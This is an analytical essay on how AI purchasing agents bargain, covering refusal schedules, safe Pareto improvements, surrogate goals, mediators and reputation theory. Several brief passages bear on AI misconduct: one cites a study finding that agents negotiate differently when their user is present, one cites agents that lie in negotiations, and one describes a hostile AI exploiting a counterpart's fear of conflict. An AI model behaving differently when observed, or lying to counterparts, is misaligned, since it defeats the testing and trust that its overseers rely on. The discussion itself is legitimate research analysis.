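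Bob could instead commit, without seeing Alice's program, to a program that lowers its demand whenever the two demands clash. This has the same weakness, because Alice's program can demand more from programs that do this.

Publishing a refusal schedule may therefore not be enough for a purchasing agent, because a supplier may do better by making it known that it never reads such schedules.

Some decision theorists recommend that an agent bargain as though it had not learned what the other side demands, so that nobody gains by demanding first. This protects the agent from a counterpart that adapts, but DiGiovanni points out that if both sides follow the advice, each is again choosing its demand without knowing the other's.

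DiGiovanni claims only that intelligence doesn't guarantee avoiding such clashes, not that they are inevitable or that risking them is always rational. Neither side can be sure of choosing the best reply to a policy that it has reasons not to look at, so the two may not end up in the Nash equilibrium that game theorists usually predict. Past behaviour is of limited help, since a supplier that has watched the agent haggle over printer paper may not be able to predict how it will behave over a ten-year contract.

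DiGiovanni also objects to explaining a bargainer's choices by saying that it "doesn't want to be exploited". This is a rule of thumb, and following it can lead to foolish choices. For example, Bob might reject every proposal to make failed negotiations less damaging because he thinks responding to Alice's proposal would put him in the weak position of moving second. He would be doing so without checking whether responding would actually get him worse terms.

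I think this criticism applies to much of the advice about refusing unfair offers. A principal who tells an agent never to let itself be exploited has not said which refusals will lead to better offers.

### The case for fair splits

Many people who have thought about this expect capable agents to settle on fair splits anyway, partly because a fair demand is compatible with more counterparts than a greedy one. DiGiovanni accepts this and doesn't expect greedy demands to be the norm. The ultimatum-game experiments also support this expectation, but the people in them mostly shared customs, and two companies' software may not.

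A commenter on DiGiovanni's 2023 post gave two further reasons for restraint. An agent might read its counterpart's code and see that the counterpart will refuse a high demand, or it might learn from experience that most agents accept only roughly fair terms. DiGiovanni replied that if an agent can read in the supplier's code that the supplier has committed itself to keeping 6, the agent has the same reason to give in. An agent can also learn from experience that some counterparts never concede, in which case insisting on fairness with everyone is risky.

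A more ambitious argument is that advanced agents will all reason alike. If my decision shows what yours will be, I can't gain by planning to exploit you, because you would be planning to exploit me. This works only if the two agents share much more than a theory of rational choice. They may describe the situation differently, notice different evidence or take different shortcuts in their calculations. They may also have learned to bargain against different populations, and a method that does well against one may do badly against another.

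The commenter also suggested leaving the problem to future AI systems, which should be better at it than we are. DiGiovanni replied that people may commit those systems to bad policies before the systems can work on the problem, and that skill at other problems may not carry over to this one.

The case for convergence is strongest when the two sides are in identical positions, because then every impartial standard recommends equal expected payoffs, but buyers and suppliers are rarely in identical positions. Even if both think the gains should be split evenly, they can disagree about how large the gains are, as with the supplier whose costs might be 86 or 90.

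### Is refusing an unfair offer a threat?

People who recommend refusing unfair offers often also say that one should never give in to threats, but the two policies are hard to combine. Suppose a supplier plans to offer an agent 1 out of 10, and the agent announces that it will refuse anything below 5. Refusing the offer of 1 would cost the agent 1 and the supplier 9, and the agent has a reason to make the announcement only because the supplier might give in. The announcement therefore looks like a threat, and a supplier who never gives in to threats would still offer 1.

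One reply is that a threat makes somebody worse off than they would have been if nobody had tried to influence them, but it isn't clear what would have happened then. The agent is making the threat if the starting point is the supplier's selfish offer, but the supplier is applying pressure if the starting point is an even split.

Another reply is that demanding more than a fair share is a threat, but insisting on a fair share isn't. This matches how most people use the word "threat", but it doesn't help two sides who each sincerely claim 6 as their fair share. They also can't settle the dispute from the payoffs alone, because either side can say that the same gain is worth more to it.

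It is harder to believe that random refusal isn't revenge when both sides claim 9 and the agent refuses eight offers in nine than when it refuses only one in six.

The formula avoids the question because it treats threats and other demands alike, but it can't determine which side's demand is unfair.

### Training agents with different ideas of fairness

Stastny and colleagues tested how separately trained agents bargain with each other. Two of their four games, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, have one obvious way to cooperate. In the Coin Game, a red player and a blue player move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player earns 1 point for any coin it picks up but loses 2 when a coin of its own colour goes to the other player, so both do best if each collects only its own colour.

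In the other two games, players can cooperate in more than one way. One is a repeated version of the game with payoffs of 4 and 1 or 2 and 2, in which the players get nothing if their choices don't match. The other is a version of the Coin Game in which players must step on some coins together to collect them. Always taking these joint coins gives the highest total but favours one player. The result is more equal only if that player doesn't retaliate when the other takes some coins alone.

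The researchers used two kinds of learning algorithm. The first, called Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, adjusts an agent's policy while accounting for how the change will affect what the other agent learns. It has no explicit standard of fairness. The second is a form of tit-for-tat. It trains one policy that maximises some measure of the players' joint welfare and another that punishes, and it switches to the punishing policy when it detects a defection. Some of these tit-for-tat agents maximised the total payoff, and others maximised the total payoff minus a penalty for inequality.

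Agents were tested with the partners they had trained with (self-play) and with new partners (cross-play). They still cooperated with new partners in the prisoner's dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game. In the two bargaining games, they did slightly worse with new partners that used the same measure of welfare and much worse with those that used a different one. Agents without an explicit measure of welfare also had trouble in the repeated matching game. Separate training runs settled on different efficient outcomes, so agents that cooperated perfectly with their own partners failed to cooperate with agents from other runs.

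The researchers then built tit-for-tat agents that could accept more than one standard. If the other player seemed to be following a different acceptable standard, the agent picked a standard again at random from its own list, and it punished only behavior that still looked like defection. The table gives their cross-play scores in the harder Coin Game, where 0 is a complete breakdown and 1 is the best possible result by one of the two standards.

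| First player accepts | Second player accepts total | Second player accepts equality | Second player accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Equality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Only one of the two mismatched pairings failed, probably because its players each held the standard that favoured themselves, while those in the other pairing were each more generous than their partner required. Making either player flexible recovered most of the loss, raising the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91.

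Flexible agents still gave way to inflexible ones, and Stastny and colleagues argue that some such weakness is unavoidable. If each player in the game with payoffs of 4 and 1 or 2 and 2 follows an equilibrium policy for the standard it prefers, neither can earn more than the lower of its payoffs under the two standards. Otherwise, it could have gained by abandoning one of the equilibria. The first player therefore gets at most 2 and the second at most 1. This matches the result of Armstrong's proposal, in which each side receives what the other thinks it should get. An agent that does better than this against agents with other standards must be using a policy that some opponent can exploit.

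The limit of 2 and 1 is also optimistic. The researchers prove that in some repeated games, agents that punish every departure from their own standard can punish each other forever.

Unlike real negotiators, these agents knew each other's payoffs exactly. The researchers also discarded training runs in which agents failed to learn the intended standard or never became competent at collecting coins. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how often commercial agents would fail. The more useful finding is that training the agents separately was enough to cause failures, even though nobody programmed them to be greedy or stubborn.

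### Making failure less costly

If some bargains are going to fail anyway, the two sides could try to make failure less harmful, but doing this carelessly weakens deterrence. Suppose both sides claim 6, and they have arranged for each to get 3 instead of nothing when the agent refuses. If the agent still accepts two thirds of the time, a supplier that offers 4 now averages 5 instead of 4, which makes the low offer profitable. To prevent that, the agent has to cut its acceptance rate to just under a third. The two sides then average a combined 7.33, compared with 6.67 without the arrangement and 8.67 if the agent could have kept its old acceptance rate.

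A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how two sides bargain that leaves both at least as well off, however they would have bargained without it. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduce the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* with an example of two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each country's parliament leaves the decision to a commission, which can demand the desert or yield it, and can send an army or only the country's leader. By default, both commissions will want to send an army, since sending only the leader invites invasion. If both also demand the desert, there is a war.

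The parliaments can instead tell their commissions to send only leaders, and to treat a clash between leaders as if it were as bad as war. The commissions then face the same choice and incentives as before, so they should make the same demands, but nobody dies if those demands clash. Each parliament's instruction applies only if the other parliament gives the same one, because if only one country left its army at home, it would be invaded.

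This relies on two assumptions about the commissions. They never choose an option that is worse for them than another whatever the other side does, so removing such options changes nothing. They also play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs. The parliaments don't have to predict who will get the desert.

That matters because predictions often prevent a compromise. In the game of chicken, a driver who is sure the other will swerve would refuse to toss a coin to decide who swerves, even though the coin toss seems like an improvement. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) makes the similar point that whether a game of chicken is better than a payment of $5 to each player depends on how they would play the game.

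In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) analyze a version of chicken in which both drivers lose 9 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. If both swerve, each gets 3. The second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second nothing. The second driver would never normally concede, because swerving always gives that driver more.

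The drivers agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on slips of paper and reveal them together, then act according to what the slips say. They arrange the consequences so that every payoff moves halfway towards 5:

| Slips | Original payoffs | New payoffs | How they get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Second concedes, first pays 3 |
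| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Second concedes, first pays 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Second concedes, first pays 4 |

Every outcome is at least as good for both drivers as the one it replaces. All the payoffs have moved in proportion, so the incentives and the ratio in the acceptance formula stay the same. A driver who refuses to swerve at the old rate therefore deters threats just as well as before.

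Destroying some of the gains can make a safe improvement possible. Sometimes the only way to raise one player's payoff would also raise the second player's, which would change the second player's incentives. If the second player can commit to destroying the extra, those incentives stay the same. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that in two-player games where destroying gains is necessary in this way, only one player can benefit.

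Neither burning nor side payments helps when an agent and a supplier are simply dividing 10. Every deal already uses the whole surplus, so the payoffs from the deals must stay the same. Raising only the payoff from failure would change the incentives, as in the example where each side got 3.

Another method from Sauerberg and Oesterheld, bringing in an outsider, does work here. The agent and the supplier bargain as usual, but commit to trading even if bargaining fails, in which case the outsider gets the entire gain of 10. They sell the outsider the right to this money in advance. If both claim 6, bargaining fails a third of the time, so the right is worth about 3.33, and each side receives about 1.67 from the sale whatever happens. They still lose as much as before when bargaining fails, so they have no reason to bargain differently, but the gain no longer goes to waste.

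The arrangement needs strict conditions. The outsider must have no influence over the bargaining, since it profits when the talks fail. The two sides must not make other commitments before the sale, or they could raise the price by promising to be stubborn. They shouldn't learn the price until afterwards, because they could infer from it how likely the outsider thinks they are to fail. The contract has to be hard to escape, because after a failure both sides would rather keep the 10.

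To see how widely these methods apply, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine options per player. Side payments made safe improvements much more common and larger. However, random payoffs don't resemble price negotiations, and payments achieve nothing in the plain division of 10.

### Changing the agent or its program

Sometimes one side can make a safe improvement alone. One proposal is to give an agent a surrogate goal, something harmless that it cares about slightly more than its original goal. Threateners then do better by targeting the surrogate goal. If the agent gives in to these threats as often as it would have to threats against the original goal, threateners lose nothing by switching, and any threats they carry out do much less damage to the principal.

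Another method uses programs that can read each other. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), by DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé, describes "renegotiation" programs, which start with their original demands. Only if those demands clash does each program propose a less destructive outcome, which they adopt if their proposals match. DiGiovanni's research agenda gives an extreme example in which one AI system demands half of what is at stake, while the other demands 80 percent and will use a doomsday device if it doesn't get that. With renegotiation, they make the same demands and still fight, but without the doomsday device.

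Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* summarises the 2024 paper's main result, which is that if all sides adopt suitable programs of this kind, none of them does worse than under the deal it likes least. This guarantee is valuable when failure to agree means a war or a ruinous strike, but it is worth little in an ordinary purchase, where the worst acceptable deal is barely better than walking away.

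### Why a side might decline

Some agents may reject a change that would benefit everyone. In a 2023 post, DiGiovanni imagines a friendly AI bargaining with a hostile one called Clippy. The friendly AI proposes Yudkowsky's procedure, in which both sides work down a list of increasingly poor compromises instead of fighting. Clippy expects the friendly AI to back down if there is a real risk of a fight. Agreeing to the procedure would remove that risk and encourage the friendly AI to demand more, so Clippy refuses.

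The friendly AI can respond by promising to demand no more than it would have if Clippy had refused. DiGiovanni calls this participation independence. The promise is hard to prove because Clippy needs to know what the friendly AI would have done had Clippy refused. Programs that can read each other's code may be able to check this, but a supplier dealing with a company's private software can't.

A stricter condition is that the agent demand no more than it would have if it had known from the start that the other side would refuse to take part. An agent that demands 60 percent whether or not its counterpart takes part meets the first condition, but it fails this one if it chose 60 instead of 50 only because it expected the counterpart to take part. If the counterpart then refuses, the higher demand makes a damaging failure more likely. DiGiovanni leaves open whether agents need to meet the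 stricter condition.

Another danger is that counterparts may stay out and bargain harder against anyone who takes part. The 2024 paper assumes that agents don't expect this, on the grounds that a counterpart who did it would lose access to the milder outcome. That reasoning is weaker if counterparts base their demands on something crude, such as whether an agent uses safe improvements at all.

Finally, the two sides may prefer different improvements and have to bargain over which to use. In their random games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments generally made this bargaining harder, because the players could then shift the gains between them. The 2024 paper gives conditions under which agents can avoid the problem, but it assumes that they choose their programs simultaneously.

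A surrogate goal may work only if the agent adopts it before making other bargaining commitments, because an agent that already knows the threats will be harmless may demand more. Developers could also rule out surrogate goals by accident. DiGiovanni gives the example of a seemingly prudent rule that forbids an AI system from changing its values without human approval. The rule would prevent the system from adopting a surrogate goal if it could no longer reach a human.

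### Using a mediator

A trusted third party can sometimes settle the matter more simply. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, describe two companies choosing whether their negotiating agents will communicate in ordinary language or a fixed format. If both use ordinary language, the first company gets 5 and the second gets 3. If both use the fixed format, these payoffs reverse. If they choose differently, each loses 2. In the equilibrium where both randomise, they mismatch about half the time and average only about 0.9 each. If a mediator instead tosses a coin and tells both which format to use, they average 4 each, and neither can gain by ignoring the advice if the other follows it.

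Madmon and Tennenholtz also used results from bargaining between 13 older language models to calculate what would happen if a platform recommended which models the two sides should use. If the platform gave vouchers for following its recommendations, the total payoff would rise by about 30 percent, and the vouchers would cost about 10 percent of the original total. The calculation doesn't show whether companies would accept the recommendations.

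A fair coin flip is easy to accept when the two sides are in mirror-image positions. The game with payoffs of 4 and 1 or 2 and 2 isn't symmetric, and a fair coin gives the first player an average of 3 and the second 1.5. The first player could hold out for a coin that picks 4 and 1 more often, and the second for one that picks 2 and 2 more often.

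## Why does dealing with many counterparts change the value of a refusal?

Refusing an offer of 4 costs the principal 4. If the refusal persuades later suppliers to offer 5 instead, the principal gains 1 more from each of them. With two purchases left, that can't make up for the loss, but with a thousand left, the principal comes out ahead if just five suppliers raise their offers. Refusing a terrible offer is even more worthwhile. Refusing an offer of 1 costs only 1, and the principal gains 4 if a single later supplier offers 5 instead of 1.

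Refusing one supplier's low offer helps an agent with other suppliers only if those who see the refusal expect the agent to refuse their low offers too. Game theorists found this expectation surprisingly hard to justify, even though it seems obvious.

### The chain-store paradox

Suppose the agent will buy from exactly 20 suppliers in turn, and each can see how the agent treated the earlier ones. Each supplier offers the agent either 5 or 1. No later supplier will see how the agent treats the 20th, so the agent will accept 1, and the 20th supplier offers 1. The 19th supplier can predict this. Since the 20th will offer 1 whatever happens, the agent gains nothing by refusing the 19th and will accept 1 again. The same reasoning applies to the 18th supplier, and so on back to the first, so the agent gets 1 from all 20.

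In *The chain store paradox*, Selten (1978) made this argument about a chain store that faces a new competitor in one market after another. The store can fight each competitor, which hurts both of them, or share the market. The backward argument implies that the store will never fight, even though fighting the first few competitors looks like a good way to scare off the rest. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Selten (1974) called this disagreement between theory and plausible behaviour "disturbing" and thought that explaining it would take a theory of limited rationality.

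*Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* (Wolitzky, 2024), a set of lecture notes, illustrates the difficulty with a store that faces 1,000 competitors and has fought all of the first 100. According to the theory, the 101st should enter because the store will surely give in this time, but that prediction has just been wrong 100 times in a row.

The backward argument can't start if nobody knows which purchase will be the last. But this doesn't explain reputation either. *Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) points out that in an endlessly repeated game the future always looks the same as it did at the beginning. If suppliers already know everything about the agent's incentives, a hundred refusals give them no evidence about what it will do next. Always refusing low offers and always accepting them can both be equilibria.

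### A small chance that the agent means it

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, and Milgrom and Roberts (1982) dropped the assumption that everyone is certain about the store's incentives. The store might, for example, enjoy fighting. In the purchasing example, suppliers might think there is a 10 percent chance that the agent's programmers have made it refuse every offer of 1, no matter how much it loses by refusing.

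An ordinary agent, which cares only about its total gains, can now pretend to be a committed one. If it ever accepts 1, suppliers know that it was pretending, and all later suppliers offer 1. If it refuses, they think it is more likely to be committed.

As before, offering 1 beats a safe 5 only when the chance of refusal is below 4/9. In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium with these payoffs, every supplier offers 5 until only two are left, because an ordinary agent would have too much to lose by giving in earlier. The second-to-last supplier offers 1. An ordinary agent refuses this offer about 14 percent of the time and a committed agent always refuses it, so the total chance of refusal is 22.5 percent, low enough to make the offer worthwhile.

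If the agent refuses, the last supplier's belief that it is committed rises from 10 percent to 4/9. An ordinary agent will accept anything at this point, so the chance that an offer of 1 is refused is also 4/9, which makes offering 1 as good for the supplier as offering 5. The last supplier offers 5 a quarter of the time, which is just enough to make the earlier refusal worthwhile, because the agent gave up 1 for a one-in-four chance of getting 4 more.

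A much smaller chance of commitment can still deter suppliers. If the chance is one in a thousand, only the last eight suppliers might risk offering 1, however many came before them. In Kreps and Wilson's example, which uses slightly different payoffs, the same chance deters every competitor while more than ten remain.

Suppliers don't have to doubt the agent's incentives themselves. Milgrom showed Kreps and Wilson that a similar equilibrium can exist when every competitor knows the store is ordinary but isn't sure that the others know it. Each competitor then expects the store to fight to impress the other competitors.

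Kreps and Wilson had to rule out some strange equilibria, such as one in which refusing a low offer makes the agent look less committed. I think they were right to, but their result therefore depends on suppliers taking a refusal as a sign of commitment.

### How many suppliers can doubt the agent?

Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, give a more general argument that doesn't require working out the whole equilibrium. In their model, one long-lived player faces an endless series of opponents who each play once. If the opponents assign any positive probability to the long-lived player being committed to its best fixed action, then in every Nash equilibrium a sufficiently patient player gets almost as much as it would if it could commit.

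The proof is a matter of counting surprises. Let μ be the probability that suppliers give to the agent being committed to refusing low offers. A committed agent always refuses, so after a refusal Bayes' rule gives

$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \frac{\mu_{\text{old}}}{\Pr(\text{refusal})}$$

If a supplier thought the chance of refusal was below one half, seeing a refusal at least doubles μ. Starting from 1 percent, μ can go to 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 percent, but it can't double again because no probability exceeds 100 percent. At most six suppliers can therefore have had this much doubt before seeing the agent refuse. For an initial belief μ₀ and a threshold q, the number of doubters is at most

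$$K = \frac{\log \mu_0}{\log q}$$

The threshold is the refusal rate at which a low offer stops being worthwhile. It is 1/6 for an offer of 4 and 4/9 for an offer of 1.

| Initial belief that the agent is committed | Doubters if low offer is 4 (q = 1/6) | Doubters if low offer is 1 (q = 4/9) | Doubters if q = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1% | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.1% | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| One in a million | 7 | 17 | 19 |

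The number of doubters depends weakly on the initial belief. Cutting that belief ten-thousandfold, from 1 percent to one in a million, only about triples the number of doubters.

The bound also shows why the number of purchases matters. Suppose each supplier offers the agent a deal worth either 5 or 4, and suppliers initially think there is a 1 percent chance that the agent is committed to refusing 4. An agent that always refuses 4 loses at most two deals and gets 5 from each of the others, while one that always accepts 4 gets 4 every time. Always refusing is therefore certain to be better once there are more than ten purchases. With 1,000 purchases, it earns the agent at least 4,990, compared with 4,000 for always accepting.

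The suppliers only have to expect the agent to refuse this time, even if they are never convinced that it is committed. An ordinary agent protecting its reputation gives them good reason to expect a refusal.

### Where the argument can fail

Suppliers see only how the agent responds to offers they make. Those who have seen it refuse an offer of 1 several times might conclude that it refuses everything and stop bidding. Nobody would then offer 5 and discover that the agent accepts it. Fudenberg and Levine's theorem needs a modification for games like this, where one player moves first and different policies can look identical from outside. Whenever it refuses an offer, the agent could reduce the problem by saying which offers it would have accepted.

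The theorem also assumes that each supplier cares only about its own deal. A large supplier that sells to the agent every week may suspect that if it gives in and offers 5, the agent will start refusing 5 as well. The agent can't disprove this by refusing 1 over and over, since the suspicion is about what the agent will do after an offer of 5. Wolitzky explains that the theorem fails for this reason when both players are long-lived, even if one is much more patient.

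Finally, a strong reputation tempts the agent to accept some bad offers. If suppliers have only noisy evidence about the agent's behaviour, and they are already confident that it refuses low offers, one extra acceptance hardly changes their minds. The agent can take a bad offer when its principal is short of stock, and another a month later. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson proved in 2004 that under fairly general conditions these lapses eventually destroy the reputation. This is consistent with Fudenberg and Levine's result, because a patient player can earn nearly the full commitment payoff on average before it loses its reputation.

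### Verifying a random schedule

If the agent says that it never accepts an offer of 4, accepting one proves it wrong. But no single deal can disprove a claim that it accepts 4 about 82 percent of the time, as the acceptance formula would suggest. Even an agent that always accepts would look honest for a while, because an agent that does follow the 82 percent rate will accept 20 such offers in a row about 2 percent of the time.

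An honest agent can also fail to deter low offers. Suppose it refuses 18 percent of offers of 4, which is enough to make them unprofitable, and each new supplier can see what happened to 20 earlier offers of 4. About half of these suppliers will see three refusals or fewer, estimate the refusal rate at 15 percent or less, and wrongly conclude that offering 4 is profitable. With 200 earlier offers, almost a third of suppliers would still make this mistake, and with 2,000 about 6 percent would.

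Muthukumar and Sahai (2019), in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, show that this is a general problem. In most games that aren't zero-sum, if the best commitment is random, it leaves the other player exactly indifferent between two responses, so a tiny error in what that player observes can lead to the wrong one. They solve this by moving the commitment slightly away from the point of indifference, and by less as the number of observations grows. In this example, the agent could refuse 30 percent of the time when suppliers see 20 earlier offers, or 21 percent when they see 200, and only about one supplier in ten would be misled. Muthukumar and Sahai also find that the committed player can gain only a little by deliberately obscuring its policy.

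The "just under" in the acceptance formula is far too small a margin when suppliers have to learn the schedule from experience. Always refusing an offer of 4 avoids this problem, but it loses every deal with suppliers who can't offer more.

A random schedule has one advantage, which follows from *The fragility of reputation effects* (Vong, 2026). Vong considers customers who are slightly wrong about what a committed firm's record should look like. Suppose a firm that always works hard gets good reviews 90 percent of the time, but customers think a committed firm would get 91 percent. No amount of effort can produce that record, and Vong proves that the benefit of reputation then disappears completely, however small the error.

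Something similar could happen to a purchasing agent with a fixed rule. Suppliers might expect a perfect record of refusals, even though bookkeeping errors and later discounts make a few refused offers look accepted. If the agent instead refuses at random, and suppliers expect a slightly higher refusal rate than it had planned, it can usually refuse more often to match. Vong shows that reputation survives in cases like this, but for a different refusal rate.

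### When the supplier is stubborn too

If both sides can build a reputation, each has a reason to wait for the other to give in. Kreps and Wilson compared this to a game of chicken, and *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) turned it into a theory of bargaining. In that theory, each side has a small probability of being stubborn, which means it makes a fixed demand and never takes less. An ordinary side can imitate a stubborn one for as long as it likes, but once it stops, it ends up conceding.

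Suppose an agent and a supplier both demand 6 out of 10, each has a 1 percent chance of being stubborn, and waiting reduces the value of a deal by 1 percent a day. A side that concedes now gets 4. Waiting another day reduces that by 1 percent, or 0.04, but if the other side concedes, the side that waited gets 6 instead of 4. In equilibrium, each side concedes with a probability of 2 percent a day, which is just enough to make waiting worthwhile for the other.

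On average, someone gives in after about 25 days. The two sides almost always reach a deal, but the delay reduces its value by about 20 percent, so each ordinary side averages 4 out of 10. In general, if each side demands a share α of the surplus, together they lose slightly more than 2α − 1 of it. If both demand 9 out of 10, they lose over 80 percent.

When the two sides differ, one of them may concede immediately. If side *i* demands a share αᵢ, and side *j* loses value at the rate rⱼ by waiting, then *i* has to concede at the rate

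$$\lambda_i = \frac{r_j(1-\alpha_i)}{\alpha_i+\alpha_j-1}$$

As time passes without a concession, each side looks more likely to be stubborn. If side *i* starts with a probability zᵢ of being stubborn, the other side would become certain of it after a time

$$T_i = \frac{-\log z_i}{\lambda_i}$$

Both sides have to reach this point at the same time, because an ordinary side would give up as soon as it was certain that its counterpart never would. The side with the larger T is weaker, so it has to concede sometimes at the very start for both to reach the point together. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time in the example above.

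| Change from the example | Chance that the supplier concedes at once | Ordinary agent averages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.0 |
| Supplier loses 2% a day by waiting | 90% | 5.8 |
| Agent has a 5% chance of being stubborn | 80% | 5.6 |
| Agent demands 5.5 instead of 6 | 40% | 4.6 |

Patience is very valuable here, and so is a slightly stronger reputation for stubbornness, which an agent might carry over from dealings with other suppliers. More surprisingly, the agent gets more on average by asking for less (last row), because the supplier loses less by conceding and so concedes sooner.

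Abreu and Gul show that the delay usually disappears as stubbornness becomes very rare on both sides. If the possible demands also cover a wide enough range, the two sides divide the surplus according to their patience, and a supplier that loses value twice as fast as the other side gets about a third of it. But Compte and Jehiel found in 1995 that the losses remain when the sides are exactly alike and can choose from only a few demands.

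Abreu and Gul treat exact symmetry as a special case, which it surely is among human bargainers. But it could be common between companies that use the same negotiating software with the same default settings and face similar deadlines. Stubbornness may not be rare among software agents either, since a fixed minimum price is about the easiest policy to program. Both points are inferences, but they suggest that costly delay could be a bigger problem for software agents than the theory's most optimistic results imply.

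### Can later suppliers see what happened?

Most of the claims below about software are also inferences. Researchers have studied reputation among AI agents, but mainly as a way to encourage honesty or cooperation. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025), for instance, treats it as a remedy when groups of language-model agents stop cooperating.

The theorems assume that each supplier sees how the agent treated the earlier ones. In real purchasing, usually only the two sides know about a refused offer. If an agent deals privately with 2,000 suppliers, and each would need to see up to five refusals before it stopped making low offers, the agent might have to refuse 10,000 times instead of five. The agent can't build a reputation with a supplier that sells to it only once. The company could publish a list of refusals, but suppliers would have little reason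 to trust the list, because a refused offer leaves no contract to check.

Making behaviour visible can also have side effects. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) had language models play experts who know better than their customers what the customers need. Over 16 rounds, experts instructed to care about efficiency were less likely to overcharge or to provide too little when they had reputations to protect, but more likely to sell customers more than they needed. A purchasing agent that knew suppliers were watching might similarly learn to refuse deals conspicuously, even when refusing did no good, though the experiment did not test this directly.

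### Can suppliers inspect or test the policy?

A supplier that can read the agent's policy, and be sure that it is the one running, doesn't need to look at past refusals. Schelling's buyer got the same advantage from a bet that the seller could see. Partial information is less helpful. In *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals*, Dilmé and Kolb (2026) add a stream of outside evidence about the store's true type to Selten's game. This makes building a reputation less attractive, and the store may fail to deter everyone even if it is very patient and the game is very long.

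Leaked instructions or talkative employees could do the same damage to an agent that only pretends to be firm, while an agent that is actually firm has more to gain from letting suppliers see its instructions.

It isn't necessarily bad for the principal if suppliers test the agent on small orders. Fudenberg and Levine's bound limits how many suppliers will doubt the agent's firmness, whatever the size of their orders, so the agent is better off facing those doubters over printer paper than over a ten-year contract. But refusing small orders helps only if suppliers believe the agent will be just as firm when refusing costs more, and people generally become less firm as the cost rises.

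Tests of AI agents may also be misleading because an agent's behaviour in negotiation can change when its user is present, which is the subject of *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026). A supplier that tests an agent running on its own may therefore learn less than it thinks about how the same agent behaves with a manager watching.

### Does an update wipe out the reputation?

When a company replaces the model behind its agent, suppliers have to decide whether they can still use the agent's past refusals to predict its behavior. They have some reason to doubt it. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares models across providers and generations, and its title states the result. A new model may calculate as well as the old one but treat counterparts differently.

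If suppliers return to a 1 percent belief after each update, and their low offer is 1, as many as five of them might have to see a refusal each time. An agent that always refuses the low offer is then guaranteed 5 from all but five purchases between updates. With 20 purchases, it earns at least 75, while an agent that always accepts 1 earns 20. With six purchases, it is guaranteed only 5, and always accepting would earn 6. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) makes the more general point that a player who might leave the game early can find it impossible to build a reputation if it is expected to leave before the doubters run out.

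Occasional updates may have a benefit, though. In Wolitzky's account of work by Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson, a long-lived player's reputation doesn't fade permanently if there is a small constant chance that a new random draw replaces its type. If suppliers think any update might have installed a truly committed agent, even an agent that has given in before can rebuild its reputation by refusing. The proof is about abstract players, and whether suppliers would think this way about software is an open question.

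A company might also give its agent a new name after a run of embarrassing concessions. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) studies the economics of AI agents without lasting identities. An agent with a good reputation has to weigh the future business that reputation will bring against what the agent could gain by abusing it now. If new identities are easy to create, one owner can also run several agents at once. Suppliers can likewise use a new account each time they want to test a low offer. Suppliers that know agents can be renamed should be wary of any agent with a short history, so a company that is firm has a reason to keep its agent's name the same through updates.

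### Who benefits when many companies use one model?

Suppliers may judge an agent by the software it runs on as well as by the company it works for. If they learn that one vendor's agent refuses low offers, every company using that agent benefits. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (2025) presents a mathematical model of a similar situation, in which copies of an AI agent work many jobs at once and a single type describes the agent's quality across all of them. But the model leaves out bargaining, and because it has one agent maximising one total, nobody in it can benefit at anyone else's expense.

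When an agent acts for several principals, a refusal can benefit them as a group but hurt the one that refuses. Suppose 100 companies use the same agent and each will make three more purchases this year. One of them receives an offer of 4, and refusing it would lead all later suppliers to offer everyone 5 instead of 4. That company would lose 4 by refusing and gain 3 from the later offers, while the other 99 would gain 297 between them. The first company does better by accepting and hoping that another company refuses. If every company reasons this way, none refuses and suppliers keep offering 4.

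One large customer can solve the problem unintentionally. A company with 1,000 purchases to make has enough reason of its own to refuse deals, and small companies then get better offers without bearing the losses from refusing. The vendor could also set the refusal schedule for all its customers, but it would then have to decide who bears those losses.

A shared reputation is also easier to lose. In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, a single acceptance reveals that the agent was pretending. If any of the 100 companies can tell its agent to take whatever it is offered when stock runs low, one eventually will, and suppliers may then try low offers on all the others.

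Suppliers might respond by learning to tell the companies apart, and they would probably be right to, because an agent's behaviour depends only partly on its model. *PieArena* (2026), a set of negotiation tests for language models, compared models on their own with the same models inside additional software that structures their work. The software raised the agents' reputation scores, but its effect on how often they reached deals and how often they lied varied by model. If suppliers track such differences, each company again has its own reputation. It can no longer free-ride on the others, and it must make enough purchases to justify its own refusals.

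## How many deals fail anyway because each side hides its limits?

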